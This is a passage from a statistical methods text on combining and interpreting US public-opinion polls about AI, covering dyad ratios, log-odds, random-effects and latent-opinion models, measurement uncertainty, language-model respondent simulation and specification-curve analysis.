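The 2024 value comes from Gallup (2024) and the 2025 value from Gallup (2025). The YouGov figures come from its March and June 2025 reports, *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), and the April 2026 survey.

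The apparent trend depends on the starting year. Gallup's figure rose 8 points between 2025 and 2026, but it is a point lower than in 2023. Pew's rose 14 points in the eight months after December 2022 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In YouGov's polls, the share at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race dipped much as Gallup's figure did, from 46% in April 2023 to 37% in March 2025, then rose to 43% that June.

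Quinnipiac's 11-point rise is partly due to fewer people giving no answer. The share answering "more good" fell 4 points, from 38% to 34%, while the share giving no answer fell 7 points, from 18% to 11% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Among respondents who took a side, the harm share rose 8 points, from 54% to 62%.

The margin of error on a change between two separate samples is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For Quinnipiac that is √(3.1² + 3.3²), or 4.5 points, so the 11-point rise is well outside the margin. YouGov's margin is about 3.9 points per wave and 5.5 on a change. Its rise from 34% to 47% over seven months exceeds that margin, but its fall from 49% to 46% in early 2026 does not.

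### Dyad ratios

James Stimson, a political scientist at the University of North Carolina, built a method for combining series like these to measure the "public policy mood" of the United States, the public's general disposition to support or oppose related government policies. *The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion* (Stimson, 2017) describes a collection of 154 questions covering 65 years. About 67% of the question-and-year combinations have no data, because pollsters drop old topics and take up new ones.

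Stimson's method starts from the ratio between two results for the same question at different times, a pair called a dyad. It doesn't compare levels across questions because nobody knows what percentage a particular wording ought to produce. The ratios are comparable because each should equal 1 if opinion has not changed. The method assumes, as Stimson told Mother Jones in *James Stimson Answers My Questions About the Stimson Mood Index* (2019), that a question is "comparable to exactly the same question at different times".

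Stimson's *Documentation for the Dyad Ratios Algorithm* explains that the software starts a new series when a result has a new name, and discards any series found in only one period. If an analyst gives Pew's 2021 wording its own name, the software drops that wave.

Here is a simplified version with Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac.

1. Set 2026 to 100.
2. Project each series back from there. Pew's 2025 value is 50/52 of its 2026 value, which gives 96. Gallup's is 31/39, or 79, and Quinnipiac's is 44/55, or 80. The average for 2025 is 85.
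3. Do the same for 2024, 2023 and 2022, using whichever series have data.
4. Move the base to 2025, now fixed at 85, and project back again. Repeat with each earlier year as the base, and average all the estimates for a year.
5. Run the procedure forwards from 2022 as well, then average the two runs.

| Year | Backward run | Forward run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69 | 71 | 70 |
| 2023 | 101 | 97 | 99 |
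| 2024 | 87 | 90 | 89 |
| 2025 | 85 | 89 | 87 |
| 2026 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The index rises about 15% between 2025 and 2026, ending almost exactly at its 2023 level. The two runs differ because the forward run gives more weight to earlier waves and the backward run to later ones. The rise from 70 to 99 is less of a pooled result than it appears, since only Pew has a 2022 wave.

Stimson's full method adds two refinements, and both work poorly for polls on AI. The first weights each series by its squared correlation with the index, so that questions that track the common trend count for more. But any two points lie on a straight line, so a series with only two waves always correlates perfectly with the index. In the documentation's example, on British distrust of politicians, every question with only two usable results has a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. Quinnipiac's two waves would therefore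 get full weight, while Pew's longer record would lose weight for any departure from the common trend.

The other refinement is smoothing, which blends each estimate with its neighbour because real opinion is assumed to change more gradually than poll results do. Stimson calls this a preference that readers need not share. It suits slow-moving opinion better than opinion on AI, where Pew found a 14-point jump in eight months.

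Stimson tested the ratio method on artificial data, using five invented questions that followed a known wave plus sampling error. The estimates correlated with the true wave at 0.983 or higher. Unlike real questions, however, the invented ones had no movements of their own. McGann (2014), in *Estimating the Political Center*, derives an alternative from an explicit model of how individuals answer, which he says the ratio method lacks.

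### The same changes in log-odds

Ratios have a flaw that matters when toplines are large. Gallup's "more harm" share grew by a factor of 1.26 and Quinnipiac's by 1.25, so Gallup's respondents seem to have moved slightly more. Counting everyone who did *not* answer "more harm" reverses the order, because that group shrank to 0.88 of its size at Gallup and 0.80 at Quinnipiac. Log-odds give the same size of change whichever side the analyst counts:

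log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

For Quinnipiac, ln(0.55/0.45) − ln(0.44/0.56) = 0.44.

| Series | 2025 | 2026 | Ratio | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 44% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| Gallup | 31% | 39% | 1.26 | 0.35 |
| YouGov, April to April | 41% | 46% | 1.12 | 0.20 |
| Pew | 50% | 52% | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| Average | | | 1.17 | 0.27 |

The average ratio and the average log-odds shift give similar results for a topline near 50%, raising it to 58% and 57% respectively. For a topline of 90%, the ratio gives an impossible 105%, while the log-odds shift gives 92%.

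The estimated change depends as much on which answers are counted as on the scale. Stimson's illustrative score is one side's share of the people who took a side. Gallup's score rose from 72 to 81, assuming its "more good" share in 2025 was 12%, the remainder after the other two answers. Quinnipiac's rose from 54 to 62 and Pew's from 83 to 85. Using this score lowers the average ratio of later to earlier values across the three polls from 1.18 to 1.10.

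### Why the series disagree

Chance doesn't explain the spread. Gallup's change was 6 points larger than Pew's, and the margin on that difference is about 4.

Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of Pew's respondents expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%, while the share more concerned than excited went from 51% to 52%. The second share barely changed because of how the question works, not simply because Pew's panel is slow to register change. The question asks which of two feelings is stronger, so someone who already answered "more concerned" can become far more worried without changing their answer. Most of the people who could be moved to that answer may have moved in 2023.

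Gallup's large rise is partly due to its starting point, a low in 2024 and 2025 that Pew did not record. Quinnipiac's is partly due to respondents who had no opinion in 2025 and have since formed one. These changes are real, but they are not the same as people turning against AI.

An average also does not show which groups changed. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, the share answering "more harm" in Gallup's polls was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The share among all adults barely changed between 2023 and 2026, so if that age group is a fifth of adults, the share among older adults must have fallen from about 42% to 37%.

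One series moved in the opposite direction, toward optimism. Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that rates companies, found that the share of the public expecting AI to be a net positive for society within five years grew from 58% in autumn 2025 to 70% in April 2026. This change of 0.52 in log-odds is larger than any of the four changes toward pessimism, and including it would cut the average shift toward pessimism from 0.27 to 0.11. It could be left out because people can dislike what AI is doing now and still expect it to turn out well. But the same reasoning would rule out combining Pew's question about feelings with Gallup's about harm. An analyst can use the ratio method to combine all these questions only by assuming that one underlying opinion drives the answers, and Just Capital's result is a reason to doubt that.

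### Telling change from noise with a panel

Repeated polls usually interview different people, so part of any change comes from the new sample. Interviewing the same people again removes much of that noise. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two 2026 surveys, 1,241 people took part in both. For each change, the center published a wave-to-wave estimate, which compares the two complete samples, and a within-person estimate, which averages the changes in each person's answers.

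| Answer | Wave-to-wave change (95% interval) | Within-person change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Opposes new data centers in their area | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |

The fall from 42% to 39% is therefore indistinguishable from no change. Opposition to data centers did grow, by about the same amount on both measures. Since the same people answered both questions, the panel could evidently detect a shift of that size over four months.

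The within-person intervals are narrower because people's answers in the two waves are correlated. A correlation of *r* multiplies the margin by √(1 − *r*). For AI's expected impact *r* was 0.64, which should cut a margin of 4.8 points to 2.9. The published margin is 3.7, probably because 0.64 is the correlation on the full five-point scale, whereas the test uses only whether an answer was negative. The two margins imply a correlation of about 0.4 between the negative/not negative answers.

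A correlation of 0.4 between spring and summer answers implies that roughly 15% of respondents switched from a negative answer to a different one, while about 13% switched the other way. More than a quarter of the sample switched, yet the negative share fell by just 2 points. Many of these respondents probably wavered between "somewhat negative" and "equal" without really changing their minds. This kind of wavering can easily produce a difference of 2 or 3 points between two toplines.

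An index with one value per year would also hide changes within a year. It would average Annenberg's two waves into one figure for 2026, and YouGov's 40%, 41% and 47% into one for 2025, when most of YouGov's rise took place. Quarterly values would keep that detail, but most quarters would have no data.

### A daily survey with constant wording

A survey that keeps asking the same question can show when opinion changed. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes one that the sociologist Jason Jones has run since 18 April 2024. Every day a program recruits 11 Americans through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and asks how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". By 31 May 2026 the survey had produced 766 daily estimates from 8,551 people.

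On a scale from −3 to +3, average support was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30. Jones reports margins of error of about 0.05, which look too narrow. His results for men and women imply that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6, so with about 330 people in 30 days the margin of error should be close to 0.18. The fall of 0.53 is still about twice the margin of error on the difference.

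In a model with two straight lines, support rose by 0.41 points a year until 18 April 2025 (standard error 19 days), then fell by 0.98 points a year. Jones labels this analysis speculative. It agrees with Gallup, whose "more harm" share was flat from 2024 to 2025 and then rose, and with Quinnipiac's rise over the following year. It fits YouGov's series badly. YouGov found that negative expectations grew from 34% to 40% between December 2024 and early March 2025, while Jones's estimate of support was still rising, and barely changed after June 2025, when that estimate was falling.

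Both surveys use opt-in respondents, and Jones's are unusually young, with only 412 (about 5%) aged 65 or older. He found that support fell faster among younger people, so a sample with a representative share of older Americans would probably show a smaller decline. A constant tendency to agree does not affect Jones's trend, but a change in who signs up to Prolific would distort it, as would a growing share of respondents who let AI write their answers.

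From 2020 to 2022, Jones ran a weekly survey that asked people how much they opposed or supported the development of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average in April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, was 4.48, or 0.48 above the midpoint, almost the same as the 0.46 of May 2026. But the earlier question offered a choice between opposing and supporting, while the later one asks whether people agree with a supportive statement, which usually attracts extra agreement. If it did so here, support was lower in 2026 than in 2022.

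## Fitting one model to all the polls

In 2026, four probability polls asked American adults for their overall view of AI. The shares with a negative view were 52% (Pew), 39% (Gallup), 55% (Quinnipiac) and 39% (Annenberg), which average 46%. These results differ by more than chance can explain, because their standard deviation is 8.5 points and each poll's standard error is 0.9 to 1.8 points.

### What a random-effects average measures

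Weighting the four polls by their precision gives an estimate of 47.0%, with a margin of error of 1.2 points. That margin is far too small, because the calculation assumes that all four questions have the same true percentage and that the results differ only because of sampling error.

A random-effects average, which medical researchers use to combine clinical trials, drops this assumption. It supposes that each question has its own true percentage and that these percentages scatter around a common mean with a standard deviation of τ (tau). The calculation goes like this:

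1. Take the variance of the four results, which is 71.6.
2. Subtract the average sampling variance, 2.0. That leaves τ² = 69.6, so τ is 8.3 points.
3. Weight each poll by 1 / (τ² + *s*²), where *s* is its standard error. The weights come out almost equal.
4. Take the weighted mean, 46.3%. Its standard error is one over the square root of the summed weights, or 4.2 points.

Four polls are too few to estimate τ precisely, so the usual correction multiplies the standard error by 3.18 instead of 1.96. This widens the margin from 8 points to 13, for an interval of 33% to 60%.

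The interval is meant to contain the average answer to all questions of this kind. But nobody drew these four questions at random from a list of possible ones, so it's hard to say which questions the average represents. Adding the 57% from October's ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll would raise the plain average from 46% to 48%, even if nobody had changed their mind.

The same numbers also give a range for the result of the next question a pollster might ask. The standard deviation is √(69.6 + 4.2²), or 9.4 points, so the range runs from about 17% to 76%. This fairly reflects how poorly the four results predict a fifth, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what Americans think. A better model has to estimate the effect of each wording, which the random-effects method treats as noise.

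### Building the latent-opinion model

For one pair of polls, the cutpoint method estimated the share of respondents giving a particular answer or a stronger one as Φ((*m* − *c*) / *s*), where *m* is average concern, *c* is the cutpoint for that answer, and *s* is the spread of concern. A latent-opinion model extends this formula to all the polls at once.

**Ordered answers.** Every question *q* gets its own cutpoint *c*(*q*, *k*) for each boundary *k* between neighbouring answers. Gallup's question has two boundaries, and with *m* at 0 and *s* at 1, its 2026 results put them at 0.28 and −1.34. The 52% who chose "equal amounts" fall between them, so the analyst doesn't have to split or drop that group. Quinnipiac's question has one boundary. Among its respondents who took a side, 61.8% chose harm, which puts the boundary at −0.30 for the same *m* and *s*, between Gallup's two.

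Strong questions track concern closely, while weaker ones also pick up a lot of unrelated material, such as how people feel about chatbots. McGann models the chance that a person at position *x* gives a certain answer as Φ((*x* − *c*) / *a*), where *c* is the question's threshold and *a* is its noise. If positions are normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the share of the public giving that answer is Φ((*m* − *c*) / √(*s*² + *a*²)). The noisier the question, the less its topline moves when average concern changes. When *s* is 1, a rise of 0.25 in average concern moves a 50% topline by 10 points if *a* is 0, but by only 4 or 5 if *a* is 2.

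The model gives each polling firm *j* a house effect, *h*(*j*), that raises or lowers all its results. It can include a similar term for a sponsor's lean.

The model treats average concern as a random walk, in which each month's value equals the previous month's plus a random step with standard deviation *w*. This lets a March poll inform the estimate for June, with less weight the longer the gap. The choice of *w* matters a good deal for AI. If *w* is 0.03, roughly 1 point of topline a month, a typical move over eight months is 0.03 × √8 = 0.085. Pew's jump from 38% to 52% in 2023 was 0.36 on the same scale, about four times as large, so the model would spread it over neighbouring months or attribute it to the polls rather than to a change in concern. Kołczyńska and Bürkner (2023) compare four ways of modelling such trends, including random walks and smooth curves called splines.

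**Partial pooling.** The bell-curve prior on house effects, with standard deviation *d*, pulls the estimate for a firm with one odd result most of the way back toward the other firms' estimates, but has much less effect on the estimate for a firm with ten odd results. Question strengths can be treated the same way.

With all the terms in place, the expected share giving answer *k* or a stronger one is

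*p* = Φ( (*m*(*t*) + *h*(*j*) − *c*(*q*, *k*)) / √(*s*² + *a*(*q*)²) )

with

*m*(*t*) = *m*(*t* − 1) + a draw from Normal(0, *w*²)

*h*(*j*) = a draw from Normal(0, *d*²)

The last step links *p* to the published topline. The model divides each poll's sample size by its design effect. McGann also uses a beta-binomial distribution to allow for some extra scatter, because respondents may understand the same question slightly differently in different years. Software then searches for values of all the unknowns that would make the observed toplines likely, and returns thousands of plausible sets of values, called posterior draws.

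#### Fixing the scale

Concern has no natural zero or unit, so adding 0.5 to every *m* and every *c* leaves all the expected toplines unchanged, as does doubling every quantity in the formula. The analyst therefore fixes the zero and the unit by setting *m* to 0 and *s* to 1 in one reference month, and fixes the direction by coding each answer so that higher means more concerned. House effects need a separate constraint, so the analyst either makes them sum to zero or sets a trusted pollster's effect to zero.

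#### What the formula takes for granted

The cutpoints do not change over time, so the model assumes that a question works the same way whenever pollsters ask it. McGann tested this assumption on British polls from 1947 to 2005, after removing two questions on education and health spending that obviously violated it. Of the remaining 362 questions, 121 had results that differed from the model's predictions by more than the model allows, and 80 failed a direct test of constant difficulty.

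Passing the tests doesn't prove much either. Two of his questions about abortion had almost the same wording, but one failed both tests while the other passed. The one that passed was asked only between 1981 and 1999, when British opinion was moving left on both economics and abortion. The other was asked until 2004, by which time opinion on the two issues was no longer moving together. Quinnipiac's question on AI and daily life has only two waves, both from a period of growing concern, so it would fit an index of concern about AI merely because of when it was asked.

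The model also assumes that more concern always means a stronger answer. But people who want no regulation would oppose a proposal to license AI companies, and so might people who want AI banned outright. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) develops a model for answers that rise and then fall as concern increases, building on earlier work on votes in Congress. The simpler assumption is probably good enough for general questions on harm and benefit, but it is poor for policy questions.

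### The published versions

Political scientists built these models for subjects such as support for democracy. The models differ mainly in how they handle the answers and differences between people.

Claassen (2018), in *Estimating Smooth Country–Year Panels of Public Opinion*, reduces every question to two outcomes, supportive or not, and smooths the results across years. McGann also uses two outcomes but estimates the spread of opinion in each year. This matters because a public can become more polarized without its average opinion changing. If only committed people answer yes to a question, growing polarization raises the percentage who do, and Stimson's ratio method would count the rise as a shift in average opinion.

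*Modeling Dynamic Comparative Public Opinion* (Solt 2020) keeps all the ordered answers. The manual for Solt's *DCPO* software lists five sets of parameters: average opinion, polarization, the noise in each question, the difficulty of each cutpoint, and a bias for each question in each country. This bias is much like a house effect, but for countries instead of pollsters.

Caughey and Warshaw's *Dynamic Estimation of Latent Opinion Using a Hierarchical Group-Level IRT Model* (2015) uses a formula from item response theory (IRT), a branch of testing research, to estimate average opinion for groups of people, such as young women in one state, instead of the whole public. The analyst then weights the groups by their share of the population, which is called post-stratification. This could solve the problem that AI polls survey different populations. A model with groups for registered and unregistered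 adults, for example, could combine polls of voters with polls of all adults and report a figure for adults. The model needs individual records, or at least breakdowns by group, so toplines aren't enough.

| Model | Answers | Differences between people | How its makers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claassen | Two outcomes | One national average | Predicted results held back from the model, with an error of 6 points |
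| McGann | Two outcomes | National average and spread | Reproduced the results used to fit it, with an error of 5.35 points |
| Solt | All ordered answers | National average and spread | Compared its fit with earlier models |
| Caughey and Warshaw | Two outcomes, later ordered | Averages for groups, then weighted | Applied it to historical polls |

Claassen's test is the most demanding. He compared six versions of his model, and even the best was off by 6 points on results left out of the fitting, which is more than the difference between many poll results on AI.

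McGann reports a smaller error, but he measured it on the same data he used to fit the model. Predicting each question's long-run average gives an error of 7.24 points, and converting Stimson's ratio index back into percentages gives 5.78. McGann's improvement over a plain probit model (5.58) barely justified the extra parameters. From 1970 onward, his index and the ratio index had a correlation of 0.93. The choice of method therefore seems to matter much less when polls are plentiful than it would for five years of polls on AI.

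The supplement to Caughey and Warshaw's article (2014) applies the model to support for the New Deal from 1936 to 1952 and to confidence in the Supreme Court from 1965 to 2010. Nobody knows the true level of either, so these applications illustrate the model but don't test its accuracy. *Policy Ideology in European Mass Publics, 1981–2016* (Caughey, O'Grady and Warshaw 2019) extended the model to ordered answers, using 2.7 million responses to 109 questions in 27 countries. It fitted a separate model to each of four issue areas instead of assuming that one scale covers all of politics.

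The same caution applies to polls on AI, because questions about feelings toward chatbots, expected job losses and fear of extinction may not belong on one scale. The *Appendix to Public Gender Egalitarianism* (2022), which uses Solt's model, includes a check on whether its own questions share a scale.

Nobody appears to have published a latent-opinion model of American polls on AI risk, perhaps partly because there is too little data. McGann estimated 843 parameters from 2,377 results. The five repeated American series on general views of AI contain only 20 results, from which an analyst would have to estimate about 19 quarterly averages, plus a cutpoint and a strength for each of the five questions. The model would run, but its estimates would depend largely on the assumptions about *w* and partial pooling.

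### Reporting the result as one question's answer

Most readers can't interpret a statement that average concern rose by 0.15. The analyst can instead choose an anchor question and convert the estimate into a percentage on that question, for example "Pew's question would have gotten 56% in December." To calculate this percentage, the analyst puts the estimated *m* into the formula with Pew's cutpoint, noise and house effect.

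The numbers in this example are invented. Pollster A stands in for Pew and has asked a "feelings" question (more concerned or more excited) and a "harm" question (more harm or more good). Each result comes from a separate sample of 1,000 people, and both questions have the same strength.

| Invented poll | Question | Negative share | Position on the bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollster A, June | Feelings | 50% | 0.00 |
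| Pollster A, June | Harm | 42% | −0.20 |
| Pollster B, June | Feelings | 46% | −0.10 |
| Pollster B, December | Harm | 44% | −0.15 |

The average in June was 46%, and the only December poll found 44%, so opinion seems to have softened a little. To find what A's feelings question would have read in December:

1. Compare the pollsters on the question they share. B's result is 0.10 below A's, so B's house effect is −0.10.
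2. Compare the two questions within A's polls. The harm question comes out 0.20 lower than the feelings question.
3. Start from B's December result, −0.15. Add 0.10 to remove B's house effect and 0.20 to switch questions, which gives 0.15.
4. Convert back. Φ(0.15) is 56%.

Concern therefore rose by about 6 points. The rise did not show in the raw average because the December poll came from the lower-scoring firm and used the lower-scoring question.

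The estimate has a margin of error of about 8 points, giving an interval of 48% to 64%. The margin is this wide because the estimate combines the sampling errors of four polls and counts the error in A's feelings result twice, since that result is the baseline for both comparisons. If A had asked its question again in December, the margin would have been 3 points.

Partial pooling narrows the interval but can also shift the estimate. Suppose the analyst sets *d* at 0.05, meaning that house effects are typically about 2 points. The model now treats part of B's low June result as chance and estimates B's house effect at −0.04. It also treats A's 50% as slightly high and lowers it to 49%. The December estimate becomes 53%, with an interval of 46% to 59%. No new poll has been added, so the 3-point difference from the earlier estimate comes entirely from the analyst's assumption about pollsters.

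#### Trying it on real polls

Pew found 50% more concerned than excited in June 2025. An analyst could have predicted Pew's result a year later from the changes in the other series. On the bell-curve scale, Gallup's series rose by 0.22 between 2025 and 2026, Quinnipiac's by 0.28 and YouGov's by 0.13, from April to April. The average rise, 0.21, would have taken Pew's 50% to 58%, but Pew found 52%. The prediction missed by 6 points, more than the roughly 3.5 points that sampling error in all the polls involved could explain.

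No constant strength for Pew's question fits both this period and 2023. Its rise was a quarter as large as the average of the other three, which the model could explain by treating the question as weaker and giving it more noise. But then Pew's 14-point jump in 2023 would mean that underlying concern had risen by about 1.5 standard deviations in eight months. Gallup's question, which stood at 40% in 2023, would have had to start from about 4% in late 2022, which isn't believable.

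The more likely explanation is that Pew's and Gallup's questions measure partly different things, which change for different reasons. The model can allow for this by giving each question its own small random walk, but this makes the intervals for the anchor question much wider. An analyst who leaves these random walks out should expect misses of about this size.

### Do latent scores look more precise than they are?

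A published index of concern is a smooth line, and its users tend to forget the uncertainty interval around it. Researchers who study democracy have argued for years about the consequences of ignoring such uncertainty. *Democracy as a Latent Variable* reported considerable measurement error in a widely used score of how democratic countries are, enough to change the findings of studies that relied on it.

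The sharpest dispute concerns public opinion. Claassen (2019), in *In the Mood for Democracy?*, used latent estimates of support for democracy in 135 countries over up to 30 years. He found that support falls when a country becomes more democratic and rises when democracy erodes. In a companion article, he found that public support helps democracies survive. Both analyses used a single best estimate of support for each country and year and treated it as exact.

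Tai, Hu and Solt (2022), in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, repeated both analyses with the uncertainty left in. Their technique, the method of composition, has three steps:

1. Take one posterior draw, which is a complete set of plausible scores for every country and year.
2. Run the original analysis on those scores, and draw each coefficient at random from within its own range of uncertainty.
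3. Repeat this many times and report the spread of the coefficients.

Neither of Claassen's findings remained statistically significant. Tai and colleagues then enlarged the data by about a third, to 4,905 national results from 1,889 surveys. For the finding on democratic survival, the intervals narrowed but the estimates moved closer to zero. Because Claassen's model reduces answers to two outcomes, they also tried Solt's model. It fitted the data better and led to the same conclusion. In 2024, Tai, Hu and Solt corrected their data by removing 19 surveys that over-represented cities and changing how they handled non-response and weights, but their conclusions did not change.

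Claassen has admitted some errors in the data but hasn't given up the thesis. In his 2023 correction to *In the Mood for Democracy?*, he fixed the sample size of a Canadian survey and an inconsistent cutpoint in an Asian one, thanked his critics for finding the errors, and reran the analyses. He denied that his departures from his usual coding rule were mistakes. He doesn't seem to have replied in print to the argument about measurement error.

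A result that loses statistical significance may still be true, because adding uncertainty widens every interval. Tai and colleagues also added the uncertainty in the scores for democracy and corruption, so the change is not due to opinion data alone. Their random draws also add noise to an explanatory variable, which tends to pull its estimated effect toward zero, so their method could understate the evidence for the finding about survival. Even with these caveats, the data can't settle whether the original claim is true, and an analysis that treats estimated scores as exact will suggest that they can.

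How the answers are coded before the model is fitted can matter just as much. Hu, Tai and Solt (2024), in *Revisiting the evidence on thermostatic response to democratic change*, fitted Claassen's model to the same surveys under 16 combinations of rules for counting an answer as support for democracy and for handling missing answers. More democracy led to significantly *more* support within three decades in 11 of the 16 combinations, and to a significant decline in none. Analysts of AI polls face similar choices, such as whether to count "somewhat concerned" as concern. A model that keeps all the ordered answers avoids that choice, but still needs a rule for "don't know".

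Analysts pooling AI polls should keep the draws and use them for every later claim. In the invented example, with partial pooling, the best estimates for A's question are 49% in June and 53% in December. Concern rose between those months in about 92% of the draws and fell in the other 8%, but a chart of the two estimates would show only a clear rise. Anyone relating the index to something else, such as news coverage or the passage of state laws, should run that analysis on each draw.

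Even the draws leave out some uncertainty, because the model assumes that concern lies on one scale and that cutpoints never move. It also treats each topline as a separate sample, although five Pew toplines may come from the same 3,488 respondents. Counting those people five times makes the intervals too narrow.

### Language models as a shortcut

The hardest part of pooling is that no pollster asked every wording. Some researchers hope that a language model could predict how the public would have answered questions that nobody asked them. If this worked, an analyst could use it to estimate how much answers to Gallup's wording differ from answers to Pew's, and enter that difference in the pooling model.

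*Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (2023) used a language model to imitate respondents to an existing questionnaire for about $18, when a survey would cost at least a thousand times as much. But it warned that language models can be sensitive to how a question is phrased, and its instructions to the model took several rounds of trial and error. That sensitivity is a serious problem for an analyst who wants to know how rewording changes people's answers, because the model's reaction to the rewording may be unrelated to theirs. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) compared questions from the General Social Survey with polls from Gallup, Louis Harris and the Los Angeles Times in the same years. That is a sensible outside check, but other firms' questions rarely have the same wording, so wording differences affect this comparison too.

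Recent work offers better measurements of the error. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 84 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, giving 1,680 combinations of group and question. In one method, the model played a member of the group and picked an answer 20 times. In the other, it estimated the percentage of the group that would give each answer.

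Asking for percentages came closer to the group's average answer than role-play did in 73% of cases. Role-play often produced the same answer all 20 times, as if everybody in the group agreed. But asking for percentages was still off by 0.147 on average, on a scale where the most extreme answers are 0 and 1. For a question with two answers, that is an error of about 15 percentage points in the share choosing one of them.

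An error of 15 points is too large for this purpose. Guessing 46% for each of the four 2026 polls at the start would have missed by 7 points on average. The comparison is loose, because Gong and colleagues predicted the answers of small groups, and the errors in those predictions may partly cancel in a national total. Their questions also covered every kind of political issue. But a prediction should be pooled only if it beats a simple guess. In the random-effects formula, a prediction with a standard error of 15 points would get about an eightieth of the weight of Quinnipiac's poll if τ were zero.

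The model also predicted average opinion less accurately for conservatives than for moderates, which would bias any estimate of a partisan gap. Gong and colleagues tried to forecast the size of the error from the question and the group alone. On held-out questions, their forecast explained about half of the variation in how well predicted answers matched real ones overall, but only 27% of the variation in error for average opinion. An analyst would therefore have only a rough idea of which predictions to distrust.

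Predictions for polls on AI could be more or less accurate than this. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. On the other hand, the survey results came out before the model's training data ended, so that data may include some of them. Opinion about AI has also moved quickly, and a model whose training data end in 2025 can't account for a jump in 2026. Most importantly, Gong and colleagues tested no rewordings, so their errors are for predictions of whole results, not of wording effects. A model that is 15 points too low on both versions of a question could still get the difference between them right.

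Existing split-ballot experiments can test this. Results for YouGov's three versions of the pause question differed by at most 4 points, while results for TechNet's and YouGov's questions on state AI laws differed by 37 points. If a language model predicted a small gap for the first set and a large one for the second without having seen the results, that would justify using its predictions in the pooling model as a weak prior on a question's cutpoint.

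Using software to match questions is safer than using it to predict answers, because a person can check each match against the questionnaires. Given the mistakes that Li's tests found, software should only list candidate matches, and a person should decide which questions get a common cutpoint.

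## Testing whether a claimed majority survives

Every pooled estimate depends on choices that another analyst could reasonably have made differently, such as whether to count people who answered "not sure". Psychologists developed two related methods for handling this problem. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, processed one dataset in every reasonable way and published all the results instead of one. *Specification Curve Analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) gives a fuller recipe. A specification is one complete combination of choices, and the recipe has three steps:

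1. List every specification that is sensible, statistically valid and not a duplicate of another.
2. Run them all and plot the results from lowest to highest. Under each point on this curve, mark the choices that produced it.
3. Test whether a curve like this could have come about by chance.

Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 specifications to test a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Only 37 gave a statistically significant result.

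The main test of a claim that "most Americans" think something is whether the curve crosses 50%. If it does, the analyst needs to know which choice causes the crossing.

### Counting the choices

The table lists the choices in a pool of AI polls, with a few defensible options for each.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All polls; probability samples only; no sponsors with a stake | 3 |
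| Recoding | Count both strong and mild answers; count only strong ones | 2 |
| "Don't know" | Keep in the denominator; drop; split evenly | 3 |
| Weighting | By sample size; equally by poll; equally by pollster | 3 |
| House constraint | House effects sum to zero; trust one pollster; use a prior | 3 |
| Scale | Percentage points; bell curve | 2 |
| Date window | Last three months; last year; all polls with a time trend | 3 |

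Multiplying the options gives 972 specifications, but many are duplicates. For example, if the analyst trusts one pollster to set the level, the weights of the other polls hardly matter.

An analyst could change the share of specifications that show a majority by adding a fourth way of handling "don't know", without any new evidence about the public. That share is therefore not the probability that a majority exists. The lowest and highest estimates, and the choices that produce them, are more informative.

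### Is AI developing too fast?

The AP-NORC Center reported in October 2026 that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026) gives the percentages for the other answers. Pew and YouGov asked nearly the same question earlier in the year.

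| Poll (2026) | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119, probability | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 1,549, opt-in | 71% | 27% | 2% | not offered |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 1,604, opt-in | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| YouGov, 25–27 July | 1,559, opt-in | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140, probability | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

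In its questionnaire, Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether AI "is advancing" too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and included a "not sure" option. The title of its report, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), rounds the resulting 63% up generously. In early May, YouGov (2026) asked "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" without a "not sure" option. YouGov calls the question it asked three weeks later "similar". The populations differ slightly, but the five questions are similar enough to group together.

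A small grid can test the claim with four choices:

- Include all five polls, only the two probability samples, or only the three polls in which more than 10% were unsure.
- Use all the polls since February or only those since May.
- Weight by sample size, or give each pollster equal weight after averaging its own polls.
- Keep the unsure in the denominator or drop them.

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications. The table shows the percentage answering "too fast" in each.

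| Polls and dates | Keep unsure, by sample size | Keep unsure, by pollster | Drop unsure, by sample size | Drop unsure, by pollster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, since February | 64.5 | 64.4 | 71.9 | 70.5 |
| All, since May | 65.6 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 68.3 |
| Probability, since February | 63.3 | 63.5 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| Probability, since May | 64.0 | 64.0 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
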